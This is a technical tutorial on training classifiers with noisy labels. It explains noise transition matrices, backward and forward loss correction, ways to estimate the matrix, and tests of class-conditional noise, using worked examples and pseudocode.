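# Forward correction and importance reweighting for training on noisy labels

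## What wrong labels do to training and what a corrected loss must achieve

Forward correction and importance reweighting are two methods for training a classifier on data in which some labels are wrong. A classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples. Careful labelling by experts is slow and expensive, so people who build large datasets often pay non-experts on crowdsourcing sites to do it, or use the search term that returned an image as its label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites label error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets.

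Both methods leave the labels as they are and change the loss, the number that training minimizes. This requires knowing how often examples of each class are mislabeled as each of the other classes.

### The noise matrix

The clean label $y$ of an example is its true class. The noisy label $\tilde y$ is the class recorded in the training set, which may or may not be the true one. The noise matrix $T$ connects them: its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the recorded label $j$,

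$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i).$$

A small example with three classes will serve for all the calculations that follow.

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Annotators here label 30% of the cats as dogs, 10% of the dogs as cats and 10% of the trucks as dogs. Each row sums to 1 because every image gets some label, while the columns sum to 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9. Some papers and code put the true classes in the columns instead, so it helps to check the sums of any matrix taken from elsewhere. If its columns sum to 1 and its rows do not, it needs transposing before it is used in any formula given here.

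Using a single matrix for the whole dataset assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A blurred cat and a sharp one would then have the same 30% chance of being mislabelled. This is rarely exactly true, because the chance usually also depends on the particular input (instance-dependent noise). Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call the assumption an approximation and defend it for cases such as dog breeds or narrow categories of clothing, where non-experts may be unable to tell two classes apart whichever picture they see.

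Class-conditional noise can be symmetric, with errors spread evenly over all the other classes, or asymmetric, with most errors going to particular classes. The matrix above describes asymmetric noise, as do most real ones. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people labeling a dog as a cat far more readily than as an airplane.

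### What ordinary training learns from noisy labels

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled as dog, and the model predicts probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The loss is $-\log 0.15 = 1.90$, even though the model gave the correct class the highest probability. With the correct label, the loss would have been 0.22.

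One mislabelled example does little harm, since training depends on the average loss. The expected risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss over the whole population of examples, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)]$. Training instead minimises the average loss over a finite sample. This is sound when the sample comes from the population of interest, because the sample average is then an unbiased estimate of the expected risk (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). A sample with noisy labels comes from a different population, with the same inputs but different labels.

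How different it is follows from $T$. Write $\eta_i(x) = P(y = i \mid x)$ for the clean posterior, the probability of each clean label given the input, and $\tilde\eta_j(x)$ for the noisy posterior, the same thing for the recorded label. An example with recorded label $j$ must have some true class, so summing over the possibilities gives

$$\tilde\eta_j(x) = \sum_i P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)\,P(y = i \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\,\eta_i(x), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde\eta(x) = T^\top \eta(x).$$

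The first equality uses class-conditional noise, under which the flip probability does not depend on the input $x$. The transpose appears because the sum runs down a column of $T$. If the clean posterior for the photograph is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the noisy posterior is (0.575, 0.38, 0.045). The entry for dog is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.38.

Suppose the model predicts probabilities $p$ for this input. Its expected cross-entropy on noisy labels is $-\sum_j \tilde\eta_j \log p_j$, which is smallest when $p = \tilde\eta$. In the example, a model that predicts the clean posterior exactly has an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for one that predicts the noisy posterior. Ordinary training therefore moves a model away from the clean posterior until it reproduces the annotators' mistakes at the rate they occur. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure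 of Ideal Noise Correction*, state that uncorrected training converges to the noisy posterior when data is unlimited.

### When the predicted class changes

In the example above, the noise changed the probabilities considerably, but cat remained the most probable class. Noise can also change which class is most probable, even with only two classes. If we remove the truck class and the animal is a cat with probability $\eta$, the error rates in the matrix give a noisy probability of cat of $0.7\eta + 0.1(1-\eta) = 0.1 + 0.6\eta$. This exceeds one half only when $\eta$ exceeds two thirds, so a classifier trained on these labels calls an animal a dog even when it is a cat with probability 0.6.

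Symmetric noise with the same total of errors, 20% in each direction, gives $0.2 + 0.6\eta$. This passes one half exactly when $\eta$ does.

| Clean probability of cat | Noisy probability, 20% errors each way | Noisy probability, 30% of cats and 10% of dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The general rule for two classes comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If a fraction $\rho_1$ of class 1 and a fraction $\rho_2$ of class 2 carry the wrong label, with $\rho_1 + \rho_2 < 1$, the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts class 1 when

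$$\eta > \frac{1/2 - \rho_2}{1 - \rho_1 - \rho_2}.$$

When the rates are equal and below one half, the right-hand side is always 1/2. The noise then moves every probability towards 1/2 without changing any decision. When the equal rates are above one half, every decision reverses, and at exactly one half the labels carry no information about the class.

Training can tolerate more symmetric noise when there are more classes. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that noise leaves the most probable class unchanged for every possible clean posterior if and only if the noise is symmetric and the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this threshold is 90%. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with increasing shares of labels flipped at random. Its accuracy stayed near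 the best achievable until the noise approached the threshold, then collapsed.

Asymmetric noise is less dangerous than this theorem may suggest, because the condition is much weaker for inputs that belong to one class with certainty. For these inputs, Zhu and colleagues require only that the diagonal entry be the largest in its row, as it is in every row of the cat, dog and truck matrix. That noise can therefore change the most probable class only for ambiguous photographs. Feng and colleagues show that, in the limit of unlimited data, a perfect correction improves accuracy only on inputs whose most probable class the noise has changed.

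For some problems, then, a correction does not improve accuracy in theory. It still makes the predicted probabilities correct, which matters to anyone who ranks predictions, sets a threshold other than one half, or refers doubtful cases to a person. Patrini and colleagues also expected it to help accuracy on finite datasets, where a network does not reach the ideal solution.

### Two guarantees for a corrected loss

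A corrected loss takes the model's prediction and the noisy label, and must compensate for the noise. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines two standards that such a loss can meet.

**Classifier consistency** means that the corrected loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. With enough noisy examples, the learned classifier therefore approaches the best one for clean labels. The two losses may still have different values for every classifier.

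A corrected loss has **risk consistency** if, for every classifier, its average over noisy data approaches the average of the ordinary loss over clean data as the sample grows. In the limit, the two averages are the same function of the classifier and so have the same minimiser. Risk consistency therefore implies classifier consistency, but the converse does not hold.

With a risk-consistent loss, the average on held-out noisy examples estimates any model's clean loss, so we can compare two imperfect models or tune a setting without clean data. This stronger property also makes the loss more reliable when the model is too simple to represent the clean posterior. Such a model can't reach the clean loss's minimum, and a corrected loss that agrees with the clean loss only at that minimum can rank the remaining candidates differently.

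Neither guarantee applies when the transition matrix is wrong. Both also describe the limit of infinitely many examples, so they don't establish how a large network behaves on a fixed dataset.

### Backward correction

The most direct way to risk consistency is to solve for it. Natarajan and colleagues did this for two classes. They looked for a pair of corrected losses, one for each recorded label, whose average over the annotators' errors equals the ordinary loss for the true class. With the cat and dog rates, and $\ell_{\text{cat}}$ and $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ for the ordinary losses under the two labels, the conditions are

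$$0.7\,L_{\text{cat}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{dog}} = \ell_{\text{cat}}, \qquad 0.1\,L_{\text{cat}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{dog}} = \ell_{\text{dog}}.$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, with the solution $L_{\text{cat}} = 1.5\,\ell_{\text{cat}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{dog}}$ and $L_{\text{dog}} = 1.17\,\ell_{\text{dog}} - 0.17\,\ell_{\text{cat}}$.

Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes and named it backward correction. Collect the ordinary losses under each possible label in a vector $\ell$, and define the corrected vector as $\ell^{\leftarrow} = T^{-1}\ell$. Training then uses the entry for the recorded label. The proof takes one line. For an example of true class $i$, the average of the corrected loss over the possible recorded labels is

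$$\sum_j T_{ij}\,\ell^{\leftarrow}_j = (T\,T^{-1}\ell)_i = \ell_i,$$

which is the ordinary loss on the clean label. (The appendix of *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* prints the inverse of the transpose here. With true classes in the rows, that is a slip, and code that follows it will be wrong for any asymmetric matrix.)

The minus signs cause the trouble. For the prediction (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the recorded label dog, the backward loss is 2.18, higher than the plain 1.90, even though the model is probably right. Other examples compensate for this, because the same prediction with the recorded label cat has a loss of −0.61. Among cats, 70% have a loss of −0.61 and 30% have a loss of 2.18, so the average is 0.22, as the proof requires.

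The negative loss is harmful because it has no lower bound. In the example with the recorded label cat, shifting nearly all the dog probability to truck changes the prediction to (0.80, 0.0001, 0.1999). The probability of cat stays the same, but the loss falls from −0.61 to −4.27, and it keeps falling as the dog probability approaches zero. Over the whole population, this shift would raise the average loss on similar photographs with the recorded label dog. But in a training set each photograph usually has one label, and a large network can adjust its prediction for each photograph almost separately. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that backward correction of a flexible model leads to negative risks and overfitting, and Feng and colleagues leave the method out of their main analysis for the same reason.

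Large weights are a further problem. For two classes, the weights have $1 - \rho_1 - \rho_2$ in the denominator. With 45% of each class mislabelled, they are 5.5 and −4.5, so small changes in the prediction change the loss a lot. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove loosens in the same proportion.

The damage appears in experiments even when the matrix is exact. Patrini and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and moved labels between similar classes such as cat and dog. With 60% of the labels in the affected classes wrong, backward correction raised accuracy from 53.6% to 74.3%. With 20% wrong, it lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.4%. These are single runs, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but a loss of nearly five points from a provably unbiased correction is hard to attribute to chance alone. Patrini and colleagues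 suspected that the matrix inversion or the changed shape of the loss was responsible. They suggested mixing $T$ with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise than there is.

Forward correction passes the model's probabilities through the noise matrix before computing the cross-entropy with the recorded label, and it is classifier-consistent. Importance reweighting multiplies each example's ordinary loss by the ratio of the clean to the noisy probability of its recorded label, and it is risk-consistent if that ratio is correct. Neither method needs the inverse of the noise matrix.

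## Obtaining the noise matrix and checking that it fits

Both methods need the noise matrix before corrected training can start, and nobody knows it exactly unless they added the noise themselves. The most reliable way to estimate it is to check a sample of the labels by hand and count the mistakes. Several estimators avoid that work by using only the noisy labels, but each relies on an assumption that can't be verified from those labels alone.

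### Counting mistakes in an audited sample

Draw examples at random from the training set, have a careful expert decide the true class of each, and compare the verdicts with the recorded labels. Suppose the sample contains 200 true cats, of which 140 carry the label cat and 60 the label dog. The cat row is then (0.70, 0.30, 0). The standard error of the second entry is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} = 0.032,$$

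so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. Halving the error takes four times as many cats. The zero for truck is uncertain too: if 1.5% of all cats carried that label, a sample of 200 would still miss them about one time in twenty.

How the sample is drawn determines which rate it measures. An auditor who pulls 200 photographs *labelled* dog and finds 46 cats among them has measured the share of dog labels that belong to cats (23%), not the share of cats labelled dog (30%). Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, call the first quantity an inverse noise rate. To convert inverse rates into the noise matrix with Bayes' rule, one multiplies each rate by the frequency of its recorded label, then divides each true class's row by its sum. Sampling by recorded label can be worth this extra step when a class is rare.

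The auditors must also be much better than the original annotators. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. Judged against the known true classes, single workers were wrong on 17% to 18% of the images. A majority vote of the three was still wrong on 9%, so a vote among ordinary crowd workers is a poor substitute for an expert. The vote also has a different noise matrix from the single labels, so the audit has to use the same labels as the training.

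The number of examples needed grows with the number of classes, because every row of the matrix needs its own. For Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from the web in 14 classes, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix by counting labels on 50,000 images that had both a curated and a noisy label. Few projects have that many. In each row of the matrices that Wei and colleagues measured, however, one or a few similar classes took most of the errors, and the rest were spread roughly evenly over the other classes. With a small audit, it is therefore reasonable to estimate the large entries one by one and give all the small ones in a row the same value.

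### Why noisy labels alone do not determine the matrix

Without an audit, the obvious idea is to treat the matrix as unknown and fit it together with the classifier. This fails however much data there is. Take the two-class problem again, where the noisy probability of cat is $0.1 + 0.6\eta$. It runs from 0.1 for a certain dog to 0.7 for a certain cat. Other combinations of error rates and clean posteriors produce exactly the same noisy probabilities:

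| Cats labelled dog | Dogs labelled cat | Range of the clean probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0 to 1 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.70 |

In the first row, the annotators are careless and some photographs are perfectly clear. In the last row, they make no mistakes, but every photograph is ambiguous. All three explanations predict the same label frequencies for every photograph, so they have the same loss on training data and held-out noisy data.

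*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) describes the general case. Whenever $T$ is a product $UV$ of two noise matrices, a model that predicts $U^\top\eta$ and uses $V$ for the correction fits as well as one that predicts the clean posterior and uses $T$. One such solution always exists, with $U = T$ and $V = I$, where the model predicts the noisy posterior without correction.

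To choose among the explanations, an estimator has to assume something about the clean posterior, usually that every class has at least one anchor point (an input that belongs to the class with probability 1). Only the first row of the table is consistent with this assumption.

### The anchor-point estimator

For an anchor point of class $i$, the sum $\sum_k T_{kj}\,\eta_k$ has a single non-zero term, and the noisy posterior equals row $i$ of the matrix. Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure for any number of classes:

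1. Train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss.
2. Run it on a large set of inputs, which need no labels, and find for each class $i$ the input with the highest predicted probability of the recorded label $i$.
3. Copy the network's whole vector of probabilities for that input into row $i$.

If the photograph with the highest predicted probability of cat has the vector (0.68, 0.31, 0.01), that vector is the estimated cat row.

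Step 2 works because the noisy probability of cat is an average of the entries in the cat column (0.7, 0.1 and 0), weighted by the clean posterior. This average is highest when all the weight is on 0.7, which happens when the example is certain to be a cat. Step 2 therefore requires the diagonal entry to be the largest in its column.

Liu and Tao had earlier worked out the two-class version, which looks for a minimum. The noisy probability of cat can't fall below 0.1, the rate at which dogs receive the label cat, and it reaches 0.1 only for a certain dog. Each noise rate is thus the smallest noisy probability of the corresponding label:

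$$\rho_{\text{dog}\to\text{cat}} = \min_x P(\tilde y = \text{cat} \mid x).$$

The noisy probability at any input is an upper bound on the rate, even without anchor points. If the clearest dog in the data still has a 5% chance of being a cat, the minimum noisy probability is 0.13, so the estimated rate is somewhat too high.

Errors in the network's probabilities usually do more damage. No photograph in the example has a noisy probability of cat above 0.7, but a network can still predict 0.95 for one. The estimator then picks that photograph and puts the rate at which annotators mislabel cats at 5%. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama found that networks are considerably more overconfident when they learn noisy posteriors than when they learn clean ones. Liu and Tao found that probabilities from simpler models such as logistic regression did not work well at this step either, so they estimated the noisy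 posterior from ratios of densities instead.

Patrini and colleagues reduced the influence of a single extreme prediction by taking the input at the 97th percentile of a class's predicted probability instead of the input at the maximum. This worked for most of their datasets but very poorly for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, so they went back to the maximum for that dataset. They suspected that the cause was the small number of images per class, but simple arithmetic points to the percentile itself. With ten equally common classes, each makes up 10% of the inputs, so the input at the 97th percentile normally belongs to the class. With 100 classes, each makes up only 1%, so the input 3% from the top probably belongs to another class. The fraction of inputs above the chosen percentile therefore needs to be well below the share of the rarest class.

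### Successors to the anchor-point estimator

*Dual T* (2020) estimates part of the noise matrix by counting labels instead of reading probabilities from the network. It splits the matrix into two, using the label that the network trained on noisy data predicts as an intermediate step. The first matrix goes from true class to predicted label and comes from the network's output at the anchor points, as before. The second goes from predicted label to recorded label, and its entry for $l$ and $j$ is the share of inputs that have the recorded label $j$ among all those the network assigns to class $l$. The product of the two matrices is the estimate of $T$.

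Suppose the overconfident network assigns the probability vector (0.95, 0.05, 0) to the photograph it most confidently classifies as a cat. Of the photographs it predicts as cats, 72% are labelled cat and 28% dog; of those it predicts as dogs, 12% are labelled cat. The estimated proportion of cats labelled correctly is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.69, close to the true 0.70. The method assumes that, once the predicted label is known, the true class adds no information about the recorded label. It improves on the anchor-point estimator when predicting noisy labels and counting them introduces less error than estimating their probabilities. The counts should come from examples that the network did not train on. If the network has memorised its training labels, it reproduces all of them, so counting on those examples makes the second matrix the identity and gives the anchor-point estimate again.

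**Total-variation regularisation**, proposed by Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, learns the matrix and the classifier together, without separately estimating the noisy posterior. The total variation distance between two probability vectors is half the sum of their absolute differences, and passing both vectors through a noise matrix never increases it. The class probabilities for a certain cat and a certain dog are at distance 1 under the first explanation in the table, 0.8 under the second and 0.6 under the third. The method therefore adds a term to the loss that rewards larger distances between predictions, which favours the first explanation. The proof of consistency still requires anchor points to exist, but the method doesn't need to identify them.

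Minimum volume has a weaker requirement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, treat the rows of $T$ as the corners of a simplex (a triangle, with three classes). Every noisy posterior is a weighted average of the rows and so lies inside it. Many larger simplexes also enclose these points, and the method looks for the smallest. It trains the classifier and the matrix jointly on the loss

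$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{n'=1}^{n} -\log\big(\hat T^\top p(x_{n'})\big)_{\tilde y_{n'}} + \lambda \log\det \hat T,$$

where the determinant measures the volume and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. The determinants for the three explanations in the table are 0.60, 0.75 and 1, so the method too chooses the first.

Li and colleagues prove that this recovers the true matrix if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". With two classes, this condition amounts to requiring anchor points. With three, it can hold even if no input belongs to any class with certainty. For example, it is enough that for every ordered pair of classes, some input has an 80% probability of belonging to the first and a 20% probability of belonging to the second.

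Total-variation regularisation and minimum volume both assume that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Human labels sometimes violate this. When Wei and colleagues had people relabel CIFAR-100 images, the most frequent label was wrong for pine trees, shrews and streetcars.

**Cycle consistency** is based on the idea that a small volume for the noise matrix corresponds to a large volume for the clean posteriors. In *Class-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Cycle-Consistency Regularization*, Cheng, Ning and colleagues train a second matrix that maps noisy labels back to clean ones. One loss fits the first matrix to the recorded labels, another matches the classifier's predictions to the labels after the second matrix has mapped them back, and a third penalises predictions that change when they pass through both matrices. They aim to keep the first matrix's volume small without relying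 on an estimated noisy posterior. The relation between the two volumes follows from a determinant identity, but they give only an intuitive argument that their losses increase the volume of the clean posteriors.

### A guarantee for finite samples

The proofs for total variation and minimum volume concern the limit of unlimited data. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, give what they believe are the first error bounds for a finite sample. Their estimator replaces the single anchor point with a group of inputs. For each class, it

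1. trains a binary classifier on one half of the data to separate inputs with the recorded label $i$ from all others;
2. accepts the highest-scoring inputs in the other half, choosing the cut-off that makes the share with label $i$ as large as possible while accepting at least a set minimum number;
3. counts the recorded labels among the accepted inputs, which gives row $i$.

The network now only has to rank inputs well, and its probabilities no longer have to be accurate. A second version of the algorithm, which trains classifiers with different penalties for rejecting an input, does not even need a full ranking.

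For a fixed rule that accepts $m$ inputs from data not used to learn it, the largest error in row $i$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{2}{T_{ii} - \max_{k \neq i} T_{ki}}\,(R + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. $R$ is the smallest share of wrong-class inputs that any rule could achieve while accepting the required fraction of the data, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned rule falls short of the best one, measured on noisy labels. (De Juan and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, put the true classes in the columns, so code that follows either paper needs a transpose.)

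For the cat row, the fraction in front is 2/(0.7 − 0.1) = 3.3. If $R + \varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the rule accepts 1,000 photographs, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16. This guarantee is weaker than the ±0.06 interval from 200 audited cats, though the actual errors may be much smaller. In the version that chooses its cut-off on the same data it counts, the constant under the square root rises from 2 to 1,000, and the bound is uninformative until the rule accepts many thousands of inputs per class. The bound loosens much less in the version with rejection costs.

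The more useful result is that the second term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of accepted inputs, whatever the dimension of the input. De Juan and colleagues also derive a bound for the anchor-point estimator with many classes, which *Dual T* had noted was missing. That bound contains the error of the noisy posterior at a single point, which can shrink extremely slowly for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Consistent with these bounds, the error of the new estimator kept falling as the sample grew in their experiments on MNIST and a dataset of letters, while that of the anchor-point estimator levelled off.

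The guarantee depends on class-conditional noise, independent examples and a diagonal entry that is the largest in its column. It also depends on a relaxed anchor-point assumption, that some group of inputs belongs almost entirely to the class. If a class has no such group, $R$ stays above zero and more data will not remove the bias. De Juan and colleagues add that the method needs a separate binary classifier for every class and may struggle with rare classes.

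### Testing whether one matrix fits every input

Everything so far assumes that a single matrix describes the whole dataset. That assumption is doubtful when label accuracy depends on the quality or difficulty of the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical diagnosis from images as the typical case.

An audited sample allows a direct test, such as comparing the error rates of 100 sharp and 100 blurred photographs among the 200 cats. If 27 of the sharp ones and 33 of the blurred ones are labeled dog, the difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of 0.065 and gives no reason to doubt that a single matrix fits both groups. If the counts are 15 and 45, the difference of 0.30 is almost five standard errors, and the single-matrix assumption fails. With groups of this size, the test will miss most differences below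 about 13 percentage points.

The measure of difficulty must not depend on the recorded label. Image sharpness would work, as would a rating that the auditor gives before seeing the label. The confidence of a network trained on the same labels is unsuitable because a wrong label can lower it.

Wei and colleagues similarly tested whether the human labels on CIFAR-10 had the same pattern of errors for images of the same class with different features. They concluded that the noise depends on the input.

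Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a test that uses the whole dataset. Under class-conditional noise, nobody can predict which cats are labeled dog, so even someone who knows every true class can do no better than guess the most frequent recorded label for that class. With the cat, dog and truck matrix and equally common classes, this guess is wrong for 30% of cats, 10% of dogs and 10% of trucks, or 16.7% overall. If a network predicts held-out noisy labels with a lower error, it must have learned something about which inputs receive wrong labels.

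If the noise in Clothing1M were class-conditional, the measured matrix would imply a minimum error of 38% on the noisy labels. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half of the images, and its error on the noisy labels of the other half was 16%. They calculate that the chance of an error this low under class-conditional noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This calculation treats the matrix as exact, but the matrix comes from a relabelled subset, so the 22-point gap is better evidence against class-conditional noise than the probability is. An error above the minimum would not show that the noise is class-conditional, because ambiguous inputs and a weak network both raise the error.

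*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) presents a test of whether error rates differ between classes or are uniform. The test does not check for variation within a class, so a dataset can show class-conditional noise by this test and still have error rates that vary within each class.

The audit should also include the option "none of these classes". A fox in a dataset of cats, dogs and trucks is open-set noise. Its true class has no row in the matrix, and no clean posterior over the three classes describes it. Adding a fourth row would make the matrix non-square, so it would lack the inverse that the proof for forward correction requires. If such inputs are common, filtering them out before training is better.

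Labels from automatic annotators, such as a language model that sorts texts into categories, need particular care. An annotator that always gives the same answer to the same input makes each error with probability 0 or 1, depending on the input. Its average error rates still form a matrix, but another network may learn to imitate its mistakes. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built datasets of images and texts with automated annotation tools because they considered artificial noise too simple. To estimate the matrix, they collect examples whose recorded label agrees with a network's prediction, train a second network on these, and count recorded labels using the second network's predicted probabilities in place of true classes. But if the annotator always labels a certain kind of cat as a dog, both networks may learn to do the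 same, and the estimated matrix will then understate the noise, a problem that a hand audit avoids.

### What a failed test means for the two corrections

Neither correction keeps its guarantee when the error rate varies within a class. Suppose annotators label 15% of sharp cat photographs and 45% of blurred ones as dogs, and the correction uses the average of 30%, with 10% for dogs labelled cat. A blurred photograph that is certainly of a cat has a 0.55 probability of being labelled cat. Forward correction solves $0.1 + 0.6\eta = 0.55$, which gives a clean probability of cat of 0.75 instead of 1. Importance reweighting should give the wrong dog labels on such photographs a weight of 0, but with the average matrix their weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, so they still influence training. For a sharp cat, the same calculation gives a clean probability of dog of −0.25, and therefore a negative weight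 unless the code replaces it with zero.

Both methods therefore correct too little on hard inputs and too much on easy ones. Using the average matrix can still be better than no correction. In this example, the corrected model classifies a blurred cat as a dog only if more than 60% of such photographs are labeled dog, compared with 50% for an uncorrected model.

If the audit shows which property drives the errors, and software can measure that property, the simplest remedy is to estimate a separate matrix for each group. Each matrix is then estimated from fewer audited examples, so it is less precise. With 100 blurred cats, the standard error of the 45% rate is 0.05. A different matrix $T(x)$ for every input cannot be identified from noisy labels without further assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that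 similar inputs have similar matrices and penalises differences between them. It also describes an earlier approach that builds each $T(x)$ as a weighted average of a few fixed matrices.

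## Forward correction step by step

Forward correction adds one step to ordinary training: it multiplies the network's probabilities for the clean labels by $T^\top$. The loss is then

$$\ell^{\rightarrow}(p, \tilde y) = -\log\,(T^\top p)_{\tilde y} = -\log \sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\,p_i.$$

For the photograph of a cat with the recorded label dog, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The network's last layer returns one raw score per class (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$ = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).
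2. Multiplying by $T^\top$ gives the noisy probabilities (0.575, 0.38, 0.045).
3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the entry for dog, $-\log 0.38 = 0.97$.
4. Backpropagation works out how the loss changes with each weight of the network, and the optimiser adjusts the weights. $T$ stays fixed.

After training, predictions come from $p$ alone, without $T$.

The ordinary loss for this example was 1.90 and the backward loss 2.18. The forward loss is lower because it accounts for annotators sometimes labeling cats as dogs, which makes a dog label more likely on an image that is probably a cat. The forward loss is also the negative logarithm of a probability, so it can never be negative and cannot fall without limit as the backward loss can.

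In code, the method takes one extra line:

```
T = noise_matrix                  # K x K, rows = true classes, not trainable

for x, noisy_label in training_batches:
    p = softmax(network(x))       # clean labels, one row per example
    q = p @ T                     # noisy labels, one row per example
    loss = mean(-log(q[noisy_label] + 1e-8))
    update the network's weights to reduce loss

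prediction = argmax(softmax(network(new_x)))     # no T here
```

The code multiplies by `T` where the formula has $T^\top$ because $p$ is a column vector in the formula, while each example's probabilities are a row in the batch. Both products give the same numbers. The small constant prevents taking the logarithm of zero.

### Mistakes that leave the code running

Because of this difference between rows and columns, it is easy to transpose the matrix one time too many. The example then gives (0.605, 0.215, 0.06), which sums to 0.88 and so is not a probability distribution. A sum of 1 does not rule out the error, however, because some asymmetric matrices have columns that also sum to 1. A safer test is to input (1, 0, 0), a prediction of cat with certainty, and check that the output is the cat row, (0.7, 0.3, 0). Testing with symmetric noise cannot reveal the error, because that matrix equals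 its own transpose.

Applying $T$ to the logits instead of the probabilities is worse, because the result then depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the logits for (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) could be (−0.22, −1.90, −3.00) or those numbers plus 10. If the code multiplies the logits by $T^\top$ and then takes the softmax, the probability of the label dog is 0.14 with the first set of logits and 0.95 with the second. The correct value is 0.38 for both. A related mistake is to pass `q` to a library function that expects logits, such as PyTorch's `cross_entropy`, which then applies a second softmax. Passing `log(q)` fixes this because its softmax is `q`.

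If $T$ is left in place at test time, the model predicts the label an annotator would record. For an animal with probabilities (0.60, 0.40, 0), the output becomes (0.46, 0.54, 0), and the prediction changes from cat to dog.

Validation on noisy labels still requires $T$. Patrini and colleagues held out 10% of their noisy training data and tracked the corrected loss on it. That loss measures how well the model predicts the noisy labels through $T$, so one can use it to choose a learning rate without any clean data.

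### The gradient as soft relabelling

What the correction does to a single example is easiest to see from the gradient with respect to the logits. Write $q = T^\top p$, and let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$. Raising $z_k$ raises $p_k$ and lowers all the other probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k).$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell^{\rightarrow}}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{1}{q_{\tilde y}} \sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\,p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k) = p_k - \frac{T_{k\tilde y}\,p_k}{q_{\tilde y}}.$$

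The fraction at the end is Bayes' rule. It is the model's estimate of the reverse posterior, the probability of each clean label given both the input and the recorded label. For the photograph with the label dog, it is (0.24, 0.135, 0.005) divided by 0.38, or (0.63, 0.36, 0.01), and the gradient is

$$(0.80, 0.15, 0.05) - (0.63, 0.36, 0.01) = (0.17, -0.21, 0.04).$$

The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is also predicted probabilities minus target, but the target is the recorded label (0, 1, 0), so the gradient is (0.80, −0.85, 0.05). Forward correction in effect replaces the hard label "dog" with a soft one, "63% cat, 36% dog, 1% truck", and pushes the dog logit up about a quarter as hard as ordinary cross-entropy does.

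The soft label changes as the model changes. The next table shows this for photographs labelled dog when the model gives truck negligible probability. In the table, "push" means the size of the gradient on the dog logit.

| Model's probability of cat | Soft label (cat, dog) | Push towards dog, forward | Push towards dog, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.08, 0.92) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
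| 0.80 | (0.57, 0.43) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
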